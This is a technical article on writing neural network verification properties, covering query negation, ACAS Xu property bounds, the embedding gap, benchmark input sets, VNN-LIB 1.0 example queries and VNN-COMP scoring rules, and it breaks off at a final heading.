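# Specification formats and languages for neural network properties

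## What a neural network property is and how a verifier is asked about it

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves facts about programs mathematically. It aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot do this. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the possible inputs are effectively infinite, so a network can do well on a large sample and still fail elsewhere.

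A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and for a neural network it is often unclear what that statement should be. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of an animal image classifier, which is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats. But nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog, and if someone could, they probably wouldn't need the network. People can state narrower properties exactly, such as that a small change to the image does not change the label, or that a credit decision does not depend on a sensitive feature. Specification formats and languages are notations for writing such properties so that a program can read them.

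### The network as a function

A network takes a list of numbers (a vector) and returns another. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In this field, that function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a function f from input vectors to output vectors.

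Bollig gives a network small enough to understand by inspection. Its hidden layer computes max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2) and max(0, −x2), and its output adds the first two and subtracts the third, which always gives the larger of x1 and x2. A second network with the same shape but less tidy weights comes close to the maximum on three test inputs, returning 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). For (100, 0), however, it returns 107.9, an error that the first three tests did not reveal.

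### The property and the reversed question

Nearly all verifiers, the programs that attempt the proofs, work on properties of one form:

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

P is a condition on the input, typically a lower and an upper bound for each number in the vector. Q is a condition on the output. The verifier receives the opposite question, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) set out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*:

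is there an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x))?

Answering this reversed question, called the query, also answers the original one, because a universal statement is true exactly when it has no exception. The reversed form suits satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which are general-purpose programs that look for values satisfying a formula. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from these solvers. The reversed form is also practical, because a single exception disproves the property, and anyone can check the exception by running the network on it.

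For example, a network with a single neuron, y = max(0, x1 − x2), and both inputs in [0, 1] might be required to keep y at most 1. The query is whether any x1 and x2 in [0, 1] give y > 1. None do, because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 0, so the difference cannot exceed 1. The answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means the property holds.

Tightening the requirement to "y is at most 0.5" changes the query to whether some input gives y > 0.5. The input (1, 0) gives y = 1, so the answer is "sat" and the property is false, with (1, 0) as a counterexample. Random testing would also find a counterexample quickly, because the inputs with y > 0.5 fill an eighth of the square. It would typically take much longer for "y is at most 0.99", because counterexamples fill only one part in 20,000 of the square.

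It is easy to forget the reversal and submit "y ≤ 0.5" as the query. The verifier then returns sat, possibly with (0, 0) as the witness, which shows only that some input satisfies the bound. Writing y ≥ 1 instead of y > 1 in the first query makes a true property appear to fail, because (1, 0) satisfies the query.

Verifiers have two further answers, and neither decides anything:

| Answer | What it means for the query | What it means for the property |
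|---|---|---|
| sat | Some input meets all the constraints | False, with that input as counterexample |
| unsat | No input meets them all | True |
| unknown | The verifier stopped without deciding | Still open |
| timeout | The time limit ran out first | Still open |

### Why a verifier may fail to answer, and when to believe it

Bollig's network that computes the exact maximum of two numbers shows why a verifier may return "unknown". When both inputs are in [0, 1], the output is at most 1. Interval arithmetic, one of the least computationally demanding proof methods, computes a range for each neuron in turn and ignores how the neurons depend on one another. The first two hidden neurons each range over [0, 1], and the third is always 0, so adding the ranges gives [0, 2] for the output. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the output is at most 1. No counterexample exists either,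 so a sound tool that relies on this method returns "unknown".

Splitting into cases closes the gap. If x1 ≥ x2, the first neuron passes its value through and the output is x1 − x2 + x2 = x1. Otherwise that neuron gives 0 and the output is x2. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the answer is unsat. However, the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every query is unlikely, which is why verifiers sometimes time out.

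Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and *complete* if the verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. A verifier that is sound by this definition could still wrongly report a violation for the range [0, 2] above. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines both terms more strictly. Its sound verifier produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and its complete verifier produces one or the other for any network in finite time. The stricter definitions fit sat and unsat better because they make both answers trustworthy.

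An unsound unsat is the dangerous error, because it comes with nothing that a user can easily check. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) therefore penalises wrong answers heavily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules, under which a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for an unknown or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply an input that violates the property when the organisers run the network.

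That rule cannot expose a false unsat if no tool finds the counterexample, so some benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples planted where the usual searches tend to miss them. SAT ReLU encodes 100 random logic formulas as networks, half satisfiable and half not, so the right answers are known beforehand. The entrants vary considerably in soundness. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample, then tries two bounding methods in turn, and answers "unknown" if all of these fail, so it is incomplete by design. SobolBox estimates the output range from samples, and its description calls its unsat answers "high-confidence but unsound".

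Soundness proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but acknowledged that this guarantee did not extend to their program, which used floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) addresses the same problem for deployed networks.

### Local robustness

The dominant property in the literature is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x0 if every input within a distance δ of x0 receives the same label as x0. Katz and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any single number in the input vector, so P describes a box around x0. For a classifier that picks the highest score, Q requires the score of the original label to exceed every other score. The query is therefore whether the box contains a point where at least one other score is at least as high as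 the original label's. Because this condition negates an "and", it is an "or", with nine alternatives for a ten-class classifier.

Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one aircraft network at five arbitrary input points, using five values of δ. At the first point, they found an input with a different label for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025, so the limit of robustness there lies between those values. At the fifth point, the network was robust for all five values, but the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for δ = 0.1. They expected that acceptable thresholds would have to be set separately for each point.

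Robustness is popular partly because specifying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. This also makes it a weak property, since a network that gives x0 and everything near it the same wrong label still passes. Cordeiro and colleagues instead define robustness as a limit on how far the output vector moves, which is different from keeping the same label, so a claim of "robustness" needs to include its formula.

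### ACAS Xu, the standard example

Engineers can state the requirements for some networks outright. The best known of these are the ACAS Xu networks, an early prototype for the unmanned-aircraft version of a new airborne collision avoidance system. The system was originally a table of scores, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how the system's developers trained networks to approximate the table, which was too large for current avionics. Katz and colleagues report that the table took over 2 gigabytes and the networks under 3 megabytes.

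Each network has five inputs:

- the distance from the aircraft (the "ownship") to the intruder, in feet
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's, in radians
- the ownship's speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Its five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system gives the advice with the *lowest* score, whereas image classifiers usually choose the highest, so this is easy to get backwards in a specification. The previous advice (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of 45 networks runs. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers.

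Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, listed in the appendix to *Reluplex*, though Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, and requires that the network does not advise clear of conflict. Its input conditions are a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06, a relative heading of at least 3.10 (almost exactly opposite), an ownship speed of at least 980 and an intruder speed of at least 960. The output condition is that clear of conflict does not have the lowest score. The query reverses the output condition, so the verifier looks for an input that meets the same input conditions but gives clear of conflict a score no higher than any of the other four. Katz and colleagues ran this query on 42 of the networks and got unsat every time.

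Property 1 limits the clear-of-conflict score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier proved it for 41 networks, taking more than two and a half hours each on average, and timed out on four. Property 7 forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, and its single query also timed out. For Property 8, the verifier found a fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

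Of the ten properties, Property 2 best shows that a verifier can't determine whether a requirement is stricter than necessary. It requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier correctly found that 35 of 36 networks violated this requirement, but Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

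### Three layers of files and languages

The network is stored in an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file, which records its operations and weights. The query is stored in a second file, written in VNN-LIB, a small language of inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs. Optionally, a person can write the property in a higher-level language that can express "for every x" directly, and a compiler generates the queries from it. Vehicle and CAISAR are the two main attempts at such a language.

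*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network and the query are deliberately kept in separate files. An SMT query is self-contained, so a network has to be copied into it as formulas. With a separate ONNX file, the verifier can work on the same file that runs in deployment. The split also avoids repetition. For example, VNN-COMP's ACAS Xu benchmark combines 45 network files and 10 specifications into 186 verification tasks. The drawback is that the query has no definite meaning without the network file.

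The third layer exists because queries are long and bare. Cordeiro and colleagues find that a robustness formula that fits on one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB for an image network with 792 inputs and 10 classes. In VNN-LIB 1.0, whoever writes the query also has to do the reversal by hand.

### How the formats became common

At first, each verifier had its own way of describing networks and questions, so comparing verifiers took extra work. For the comparison in *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues ran four SMT solvers and one optimisation solver on the same networks. They wrote every ReLU as an if-then-else expression for the SMT solvers, and as six constraints with two extra yes-or-no variables for the optimisation solver.

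VNN-COMP began in 2020 and has used ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications since 2021. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues described the language later, in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (2023). They acknowledge that the competition was already using a preliminary version, but argue that the lack of an accepted standard still made results hard to reproduce and benchmarks hard to share. They use "VNN-LIB" to mean the network format and the query language together, whereas later authors mostly mean the query language alone.

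VNN-LIB 1.0 was widely used but had no formal syntax, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers came to accept mutually incompatible variants of it. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The new version has a formal grammar, a formal semantics and support for queries about several networks. At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and tools fell back on 1.0 when they could not read a construct in 2.0. The organisers aim to move entirely to 2.0 in 2027.

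## Translating a requirement about the world into constraints on network inputs

People state requirements in feet, degrees or sentences, but a network takes a vector that another program has prepared. Anyone writing a query must first work out which vectors correspond to the situations the requirement covers.

### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, divide a system that contains a network into four parts:

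- the embedding function e, which turns quantities in the problem space, such as metres or text, into a network input
- the network f
- the un-embedding function u, which turns the network's output back into something people can interpret, such as a piece of advice
- the surrounding program s, which uses the result and, for a controller, includes a model of the environment

The requirement is about all four together, written s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where u ∘ f ∘ e means applying e first, then f, then u. The verifier receives only f. To connect the two, the proof uses one property for the whole system (Ψ), one for the function that the network helps to compute (Φ) and one for the network alone (Ξ). It then needs three lemmas:

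1. For every function h, if Φ(h) then Ψ(s(h)).
2. For every network g, if Ξ(g) then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
3. Ξ(f).

The example in *Vehicle* is a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. Ψ requires that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. Φ is about the controller, which receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y. If both are within 3.25 metres of the centre (half the road's width plus the sensor error), the controller's output plus 2x − y must stay between −1.25 and 1.25. Daggitt and colleagues proved the lemma about the surrounding program in the interactive theorem prover Agda, which checks proofs written by a person. The embedding function converts a reading of x metres to the network input (x + 4)/8, so Ξ is about two inputs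 between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

A verifier can prove Ξ(f), and a theorem prover suits the lemma about the surrounding program, but neither suits the lemma that links Ξ to Φ. Verifiers cannot handle the discrete values and arbitrary computations that e and u may contain. Using a theorem prover would require writing out Ξ by hand, which could mean constraints on tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to prove this lemma the embedding gap. The term also covers the mismatch between the property people state and the one the verifier checks. People usually write the requirement three times, for training, for the verifier and for the theorem prover, and judge informally that the three versions agree. The Vehicle language instead derives the input constraints automatically from a definition of e.

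### ACAS Xu Property 3 in numbers

For the ACAS Xu networks, e is a formula with two constants per input. The documentation of their original file format on GitHub describes it as subtracting a mean and dividing by a range:

network input = (value − mean) / range

The header of each network file lists the constants. A copy of one such file at auro.re gives the following bounds for Property 3, which covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship:

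| Input | Values covered | Mean | Range | Bounds on the network input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.303531 to −0.298553 |
| Angle to intruder (rad) | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | 6.283185 | −0.009549 to 0.009549 |
| Relative heading (rad) | 3.10 to 3.141593 | 0 | 6.283185 | 0.493380 to 0.5 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | 980 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
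| Intruder speed (ft/s) | 960 to 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The lower distance bound, for example, is (1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = −0.303531. The CAISAR platform's tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* uses the same ten bounds.

The requirement sets no upper limit on the heading or on either speed. The limits of 3.141593 radians and 1,200 feet per second come from the file header, which records the range of values seen in training. A proof therefore does not cover an ownship flying at 1,300 feet per second, unless the deployed software reduces such speeds to 1,200 before passing them to the network.

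The heading condition, "at least 3.10", covers intruders whose course deviates from head-on by up to 2.4 degrees to one side, but omits those that deviate by the same amount to the other side. Headings run from −π to π, so a relative heading of −3.12 is also almost exactly opposite to the ownship's, but it does not satisfy the condition.

Property 3 needs no conversion of the outputs, because it only compares the five scores, which all use the same mean and range. Property 1 does, because it limits the clear-of-conflict score to 1,500. With an output mean of 7.5189 and an output range of 373.94992, the limit on the network's raw output is (1,500 − 7.5189) / 373.94992 = 3.9911.

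Whoever chose the thresholds in Property 1 presumably translated in the opposite direction, picking round numbers in the normalised input space and converting them to physical units. The property counts an intruder as "distant" from 55,947.691 feet, which normalises to exactly 0.6. The two speed limits, 1,145 and 60 feet per second, normalise to 0.45 and −0.45.

### What one wrong constant does

A wrong constant causes no error message. The verifier simply solves the problem for a different set of situations.

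Distance must be divided by its range of 60,261, but the header gives its limits as 0 and 60,760 feet, which makes it easy to divide by 60,760 by mistake. The resulting bounds, −0.301038 and −0.296101, differ from the correct ones by less than 1%, but they correspond to distances of about 1,650 to 1,948 feet. An unsat answer would not cover intruders between 1,500 and 1,650 feet, the nearer half of the required range. A counterexample at 1,900 feet would be a genuine network input but would not violate the requirement.

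As of September 2025, the Vehicle tutorial contained a real example of this. It computed each range as the maximum minus the minimum, but gave the ownship's minimum speed as 0, where the file header has 100. It therefore divided by 1,200 instead of 1,100, and 980 feet per second became 0.275 instead of 0.3. If the tutorial used the standard network, 0.275 represents 952.5 feet per second. The counterexample it printed with an ownship speed of 980 would then have a true speed of 952.5, which is outside Property 3, although the network may still violate the property at some other input. Comments in the same specification gave the distance in metres and the speeds in metres per second, but the constants were in feet. Vehicle's type checker rejects a reference to a sixth input of a five-input network, but it does not detect wrong constants or units.

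Correct constants can also be paired with the wrong network file. The networks in one MathWorks ACAS Xu example take measurements in their ordinary units, so a query with the normalised bounds would specify a distance of −0.3 and speeds of at most 0.5 in those units.

### What the verifier's answer leaves to the rest of the system

Even if every bound is right, an unsat answer for Property 3 proves only Ξ(f). A network could satisfy Property 3 everywhere and the aircraft could still collide. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 980 and 960 feet per second close 1,940 feet every second, so they cover a horizontal separation of 1,800 feet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways. The documentation of one verification tool, VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, seems to overstate such a result when it describes it as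 "exactly what we need for collision avoidance safety".

Whether they do depends mostly on the network's earlier advice and on how both aircraft moved in response. This part of the argument belongs to s, and most work on these networks leaves it out. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop of network and aircraft and found it unsafe.

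### Input sets that don't match the real situations

ACAS Xu is an easy case because e, the map from physical quantities to network inputs, rescales each number separately. A box in feet and radians becomes a box of network inputs that covers every situation in the original and adds no impossible inputs. For most networks, the input set matches the real situations less closely. If the set misses real situations, an unsat answer does not cover them. If it includes inputs that cannot occur, the verifier may return one as a counterexample, so a network that works in practice can fail the check.

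In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, an input x is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A query can encode this exactly as "x = 0 or x = 1", but every such alternative makes verification take much more computation. People therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also admits impossible values such as 0.97. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, uses the network itself to exclude such values. Half of the network computes a second output that is positive whenever some input is neither 0 nor 1, and the query requires this output to be at most 0.

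Impossible inputs can also make the requirement unfair. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, ml4acopf, concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid for a given pattern of demand. Its proposers perturb a pattern with a known feasible solution, but acknowledge that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws. A perturbed pattern might have no feasible solution, in which case a violation would not indicate a fault in the network.

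### A camera movement as pixel bounds

In the MetaRoom benchmark, the network assigns one of 20 labels to a 32 by 56 pixel image from an indoor robot's camera. The label should stay the same when the camera shifts slightly along one axis or turns slightly about another. Here e is a program that renders the image for any camera position from a dense cloud of measured points. The query lets each pixel vary freely between the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement.

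The pixel bounds allow a great many images that no camera position produces. The movement has only one degree of freedom, so the real images form a curve in a space of 5,376 dimensions (one for each colour of each pixel), but the query covers the whole box around that curve. For example, one of two pixels at the edge of an object might brighten from 0 to 1 while the other darkens from 1 to 0, so that their values always add up to 1. The bounds would also allow both to be 0 or both to be 1.

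A proof for the box covers every image on the curve, so it also applies to the real movement, provided the bounds hold for the entire movement and not only for sampled positions. The movement is only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The input set leaves out larger movements, movement along other axes, both movements at once, and changes in lighting. A wider movement would widen the pixel limits and include even more impossible images.

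A counterexample from this benchmark is weak evidence of a real misclassification, because it probably combines pixel values that no single position would produce together. But since only one quantity varies, anyone with the point cloud can look for a real misclassification by rendering images at many positions within the movement.

### A generative network in front of the classifier

Impossible combinations of pixels are less of a problem if a second network generates the images. The distribution-shift benchmark joins a generative network and a classifier of handwritten digits into a single network. The generator takes an image of a digit and a short "latent" vector that encodes shear, a distortion that slants the digit. In each query, the image is fixed and the latent vector varies within a ball around the mean distortion for that image, which a third network has computed. The classifier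 must recognise the digit correctly in every image generated from this ball.

Part of the embedding is now learned, and no formula relates the generated images to real slanted digits. The input set misses any slant that the generator cannot reproduce and all other kinds of change, such as a thicker pen. It also includes any artefacts the generator introduces, possibly even digits so distorted that the original label no longer fits. A proof therefore applies to the generator's images, and to real handwriting only as far as the generator covers it. Counterexamples are easier to judge than MetaRoom's because people can look at the generated image. If it shows a plausible slanted 4 that the classifier labels as a 9, the fault is probably real.

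The LinearizeNN benchmark uses a generator so that the query can constrain problem-space quantities directly. The generator turns an aircraft's sideways position on a taxiway and its heading error into a camera image, which a second network uses to steer the aircraft. Two further inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. This is much closer to how an engineer would state the requirement, but it leaves doubt about whether the generator's images resemble the real camera's.

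### Sentences as boxes

The safeNLP benchmark applies the same kind of query to text. It has two small classifiers, which could screen the messages that a chatbot receives. One is for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which EU legislation requires chatbots to answer truthfully, and the other is for medical queries. The proposers built each input set in four steps:

1. They took a sentence from the class that the network should recognise.
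2. They generated variants with the same meaning by altering characters, altering words and having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. They turned each variant into a vector of 30 numbers, using a language model called Sentence-BERT.
4. They took the smallest box that contains all of these vectors.

For each of the benchmark's 1,080 queries, the verifier checks whether the box contains a point that the classifier assigns to the other class. The verifier receives only the classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Sentence-BERT is part of e, so the proof does not cover it.

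Each box covers only the rephrasings whose vectors fall inside it, and people can ask whether they are talking to a machine in far more ways than any generator will list. Nearly all the points inside the box correspond to no sentence, because the vectors of actual sentences are isolated points in a continuous space. Some points may belong to sentences with a different meaning, and for those the query requires the wrong label.

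An unsat answer covers the generated variants, but running the classifier on that finite list would have shown the same thing. The proof adds information only about other sentences that fall inside the box, and it does not show how many there are or whether they mean the same thing. The proposers also trained both networks against attacks inside such boxes, so a high success rate partly reflects how well that training worked. A counterexample is hard to use because it consists of 30 numbers, and the benchmark has no function that turns them back into a sentence. One could search for sentences with similar vectors, but the classifier may well label those correctly.

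### Letting a trained network define the condition

All these boxes and generators approximate the data manifold, the set of inputs that the network will receive in operation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of this set, and that specifications usually approximate it with small regions around the training inputs. An alternative is a learned predicate, a trained network that checks whether an input or an output fits a description. A requirement for a car could then read "for every image in which the detector reports a stop sign, the controller brakes", and nobody would need to define a stop sign in terms of pixels.

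The cGAN benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a neural network to express its output requirement. Its generator receives a distance and four noise values and is meant to produce an image of the road with a vehicle at that distance. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. The query restricts the requested distance to a small range and checks whether the estimate can fall outside a slightly larger range. This replaces the actual requirement, that the vehicle appears at the requested distance, with agreement between the two networks. If the generator draws the vehicle too close and the discriminator makes the matching error, the property holds even though the vehicle is at the wrong distance. Such errors are plausible because developers train the two networks together.

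The main objection to learned predicates is that nobody has verified the predicate. Verifying the stop-sign detector would require an exact definition of a stop sign, which the detector was used to avoid writing. Good test results help less than one might expect. The proof does not cover real signs that the detector misses. False alarms matter even if they are extremely rare on ordinary photographs, because the verifier searches all possible images. It may return, as a counterexample, a noise pattern that triggers the detector but for which the controller is right not to brake.

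A learned predicate may still be better than a box constraint on pixel values, as long as its accuracy is stated as an assumption alongside the result. Measuring the detector's error rate on labelled images is much easier than defining a stop sign. The verification can also be repeated with a detector trained on different data. If the result changes, it depended on the detector at least as much as on the controller.

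## Writing a query in VNN-LIB 1.0 for an ONNX network

A requirement written as bounds on the network's inputs and a condition on its outputs translates almost directly into VNN-LIB 1.0. The notation comes from SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers. Every expression is in parentheses and starts with its operator, so X_0 ≤ 0.5 becomes `(<= X_0 0.5)`. A semicolon starts a comment.

### ACAS Xu Property 3 in full

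Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The query has to describe the violation, so it asserts that clear of conflict *does* get the lowest score:

```
; ACAS Xu Property 3
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)
(declare-const X_3 Real)
(declare-const X_4 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
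(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_4 Real)

; distance, 1500 to 1800 ft
(assert (>= X_0 -0.303532))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.298552))
; angle to intruder, -0.06 to 0.06 rad
(assert (>= X_1 -0.009550))
(assert (<= X_1 0.009550))
; relative heading, at least 3.10 rad
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
; ownship speed, at least 980 ft/s
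(assert (>= X_3 0.3))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
; intruder speed, at least 960 ft/s
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))
(assert (<= X_4 0.5))

; violation: clear of conflict has the lowest score
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The file first declares its variables, X for inputs and Y for outputs. Numbering starts at zero and follows the order of the network's inputs and outputs, so X_0 is the distance and Y_0 is the score for clear of conflict. Each `assert` adds a constraint, and an input satisfies the query only if it and its output meet every constraint. A tie for the lowest score also satisfies the last four lines, so a tie counts as a violation.

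The query gives the normalised bounds to six decimals, with lower bounds rounded down and upper bounds rounded up so that the box contains the whole required region. Rounding to the nearest value would have cut about a hundredth of a foot off each end of the distance range.

Nothing in the file relates the Y variables to the X variables. An ordinary SMT solver given only this file would immediately return `sat`, for example with every Y equal to 0. A neural network verifier also receives the ONNX file and treats Y as the network's output for X.

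In the competition's files, an output constraint such as y1 ≤ y2 is part of the violation. The last four lines are easy to misread as the requirement, and the VeriVITAL tutorial on this benchmark explains such a constraint as something the network must satisfy.

### Local robustness for three classes

The second query is for a classifier that takes a 2×2 greyscale image and returns a score for each of three classes, with the highest score determining the label. The image in this query has the values 0.2 and 0.5 in its top row and 0.9 and 0.6 in its bottom row, and the network labels it class 0. The label should stay the same when each pixel changes by at most 0.05.

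```
; local robustness, class 0, radius 0.05
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)
(declare-const X_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.15))
(assert (<= X_0 0.25))
(assert (>= X_1 0.45))
(assert (<= X_1 0.55))
(assert (>= X_2 0.85))
(assert (<= X_2 0.95))
(assert (>= X_3 0.55))
(assert (<= X_3 0.65))

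; violation: class 1 or class 2 reaches the score of class 0
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))
  (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))))
```

The network fails if either wrong class scores at least as high as class 0, so the output condition is an `or`. Two separate assertions would require both wrong classes to do so at once. Scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 are a misclassification but would not satisfy that query, so the verifier could return `unsat` for a network that isn't robust.

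The opposite mistake is possible with Property 3. Its four comparisons must all hold together, and joining them with `or` would make a counterexample of every input on which clear of conflict beats at least one other advisory.

Each alternative has its own `and`, even with only one comparison, because competition files use disjunctions of conjunctions. The version 2.0 grammar requires at least two conditions inside an `and`, so these lines need editing before a 2.0 parser will accept them.

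### Numbering a multi-dimensional input

The image in the robustness query is a grid, but the file has a single list of variables. The usual rule is row-major order, which goes through the first row from left to right, then the second, and so on:

number = row × (number of columns) + column

The top-right pixel (row 0, column 1) is therefore X_1 and the bottom-left pixel (row 1, column 0) is X_2.

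The same rule applies to arrays with more dimensions, with the last index changing fastest. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels typically enters a network as an array of shape 1 × 3 × 224 × 224, where the 1 is the number of images and the 3 is the number of colour channels. Each channel holds 50,176 pixels, so the pixel in channel 1, row 2, column 3 is number 1 × 50,176 + 2 × 224 + 3 = 50,627. The query needs 150,528 input variables and twice as many bounds.

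Demarchi and colleagues allow two notations for these variables. The "unrolled" notation uses a single number, as above. The "matrix" notation writes each index separately, so the top-right pixel of the small image is X_0-1. They recommend the matrix notation because it is clearer.

It would also have avoided an error in their paper. They state that the unrolled notation follows row-major order, but their formula makes the first index change fastest, which is column-major order. For the small image, the formula gives row + 2 × column, so the top-right pixel becomes X_2 and the bottom-left pixel becomes X_1.

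Anyone who followed the formula would swap the bounds of these two pixels and verify robustness around a different image. No tool could detect the swap from the file, because a version 1.0 query does not record the input's shape. For the colour image, the formula gives number 2,023 instead of 50,627.

### Instances, timeouts and answer files in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP did more than any document to settle how people write these files. Each *instance* in the competition consists of a network file, a query file and a timeout. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 images to check. Each team supplies a script that runs its tool on an instance automatically.

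Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its timeouts, which can total at most six hours. That allows six instances of an hour each, or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. The timeouts for the 186 ACAS Xu instances can average at most 116 seconds.

The most important convention for a query writer is that the file states the negation of the property to be proved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition interprets every query file as the definition of a counterexample.

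The input and output parts of a query may each be a disjunction of conjunctions, so the input part can cover several separate boxes and the output part can describe several kinds of failure. Verifiers can process this form easily because they can check the alternatives one at a time and answer unsat once they have ruled out all of them.

A disjunction of conjunctions can become very long. An input with 20 features that are each 0 or 1 has 2²⁰ combinations, so describing it exactly takes 1,048,576 alternatives. Writing 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 for each feature takes only 40 lines, which helps explain why people use these bounds even though they allow impossible values between 0 and 1.

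A tool that answers sat must also write a counterexample file. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) introduced a common format for this file, similar to VNN-LIB, in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. The file should give a value for every input and every output. For Property 3, these are the five numbers describing an encounter and the five scores the network returns for it.

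In 2025, some tools left out the outputs or gave values that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, the program the organisers used to run the networks. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ignored all reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. In 2026, the organisers added stricter rules on numerical tolerance.

### Scoring, and who has to prove what

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses, or about 94%, are right. In 2022, the penalty was 100 points, which put the threshold at about 91%. That year, the fastest tool on each instance also received two extra points, and the second fastest received one. The 2025 and 2026 competitions had no such bonus, so a tool could use the whole time limit without losing points.

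The organisers then convert each tool's points on a benchmark to a percentage of the best tool's points, so the best tool scores 100 and every benchmark has equal weight. As a result, a mistake lowers a tool's score much more on a small benchmark. Suppose the best tool solves every instance, and another tool gets one wrong and solves the rest. On a benchmark of 186 instances, the second tool earns 1,700 points out of 1,860, for a score of about 91. On a benchmark of 10 instances, it earns 90 − 150 = −60 points out of 100, for a score of −60.

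Tool teams vote on the benchmarks. Those supported by at least half the teams form the regular track, and the others go to an extended track, which has its own scores.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They require a tool that claims a violation to supply a counterexample, because they can check one by running the network once. They cannot check a bare unsat result this way.

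Under this rule, a tool that finds a real violation but writes the pixels to the file in the wrong order still has its answer counted as incorrect. Roy and colleagues mention proposals for a standard format for proof certificates, which would let others check unsat answers too.

### What the 2023 paper settled

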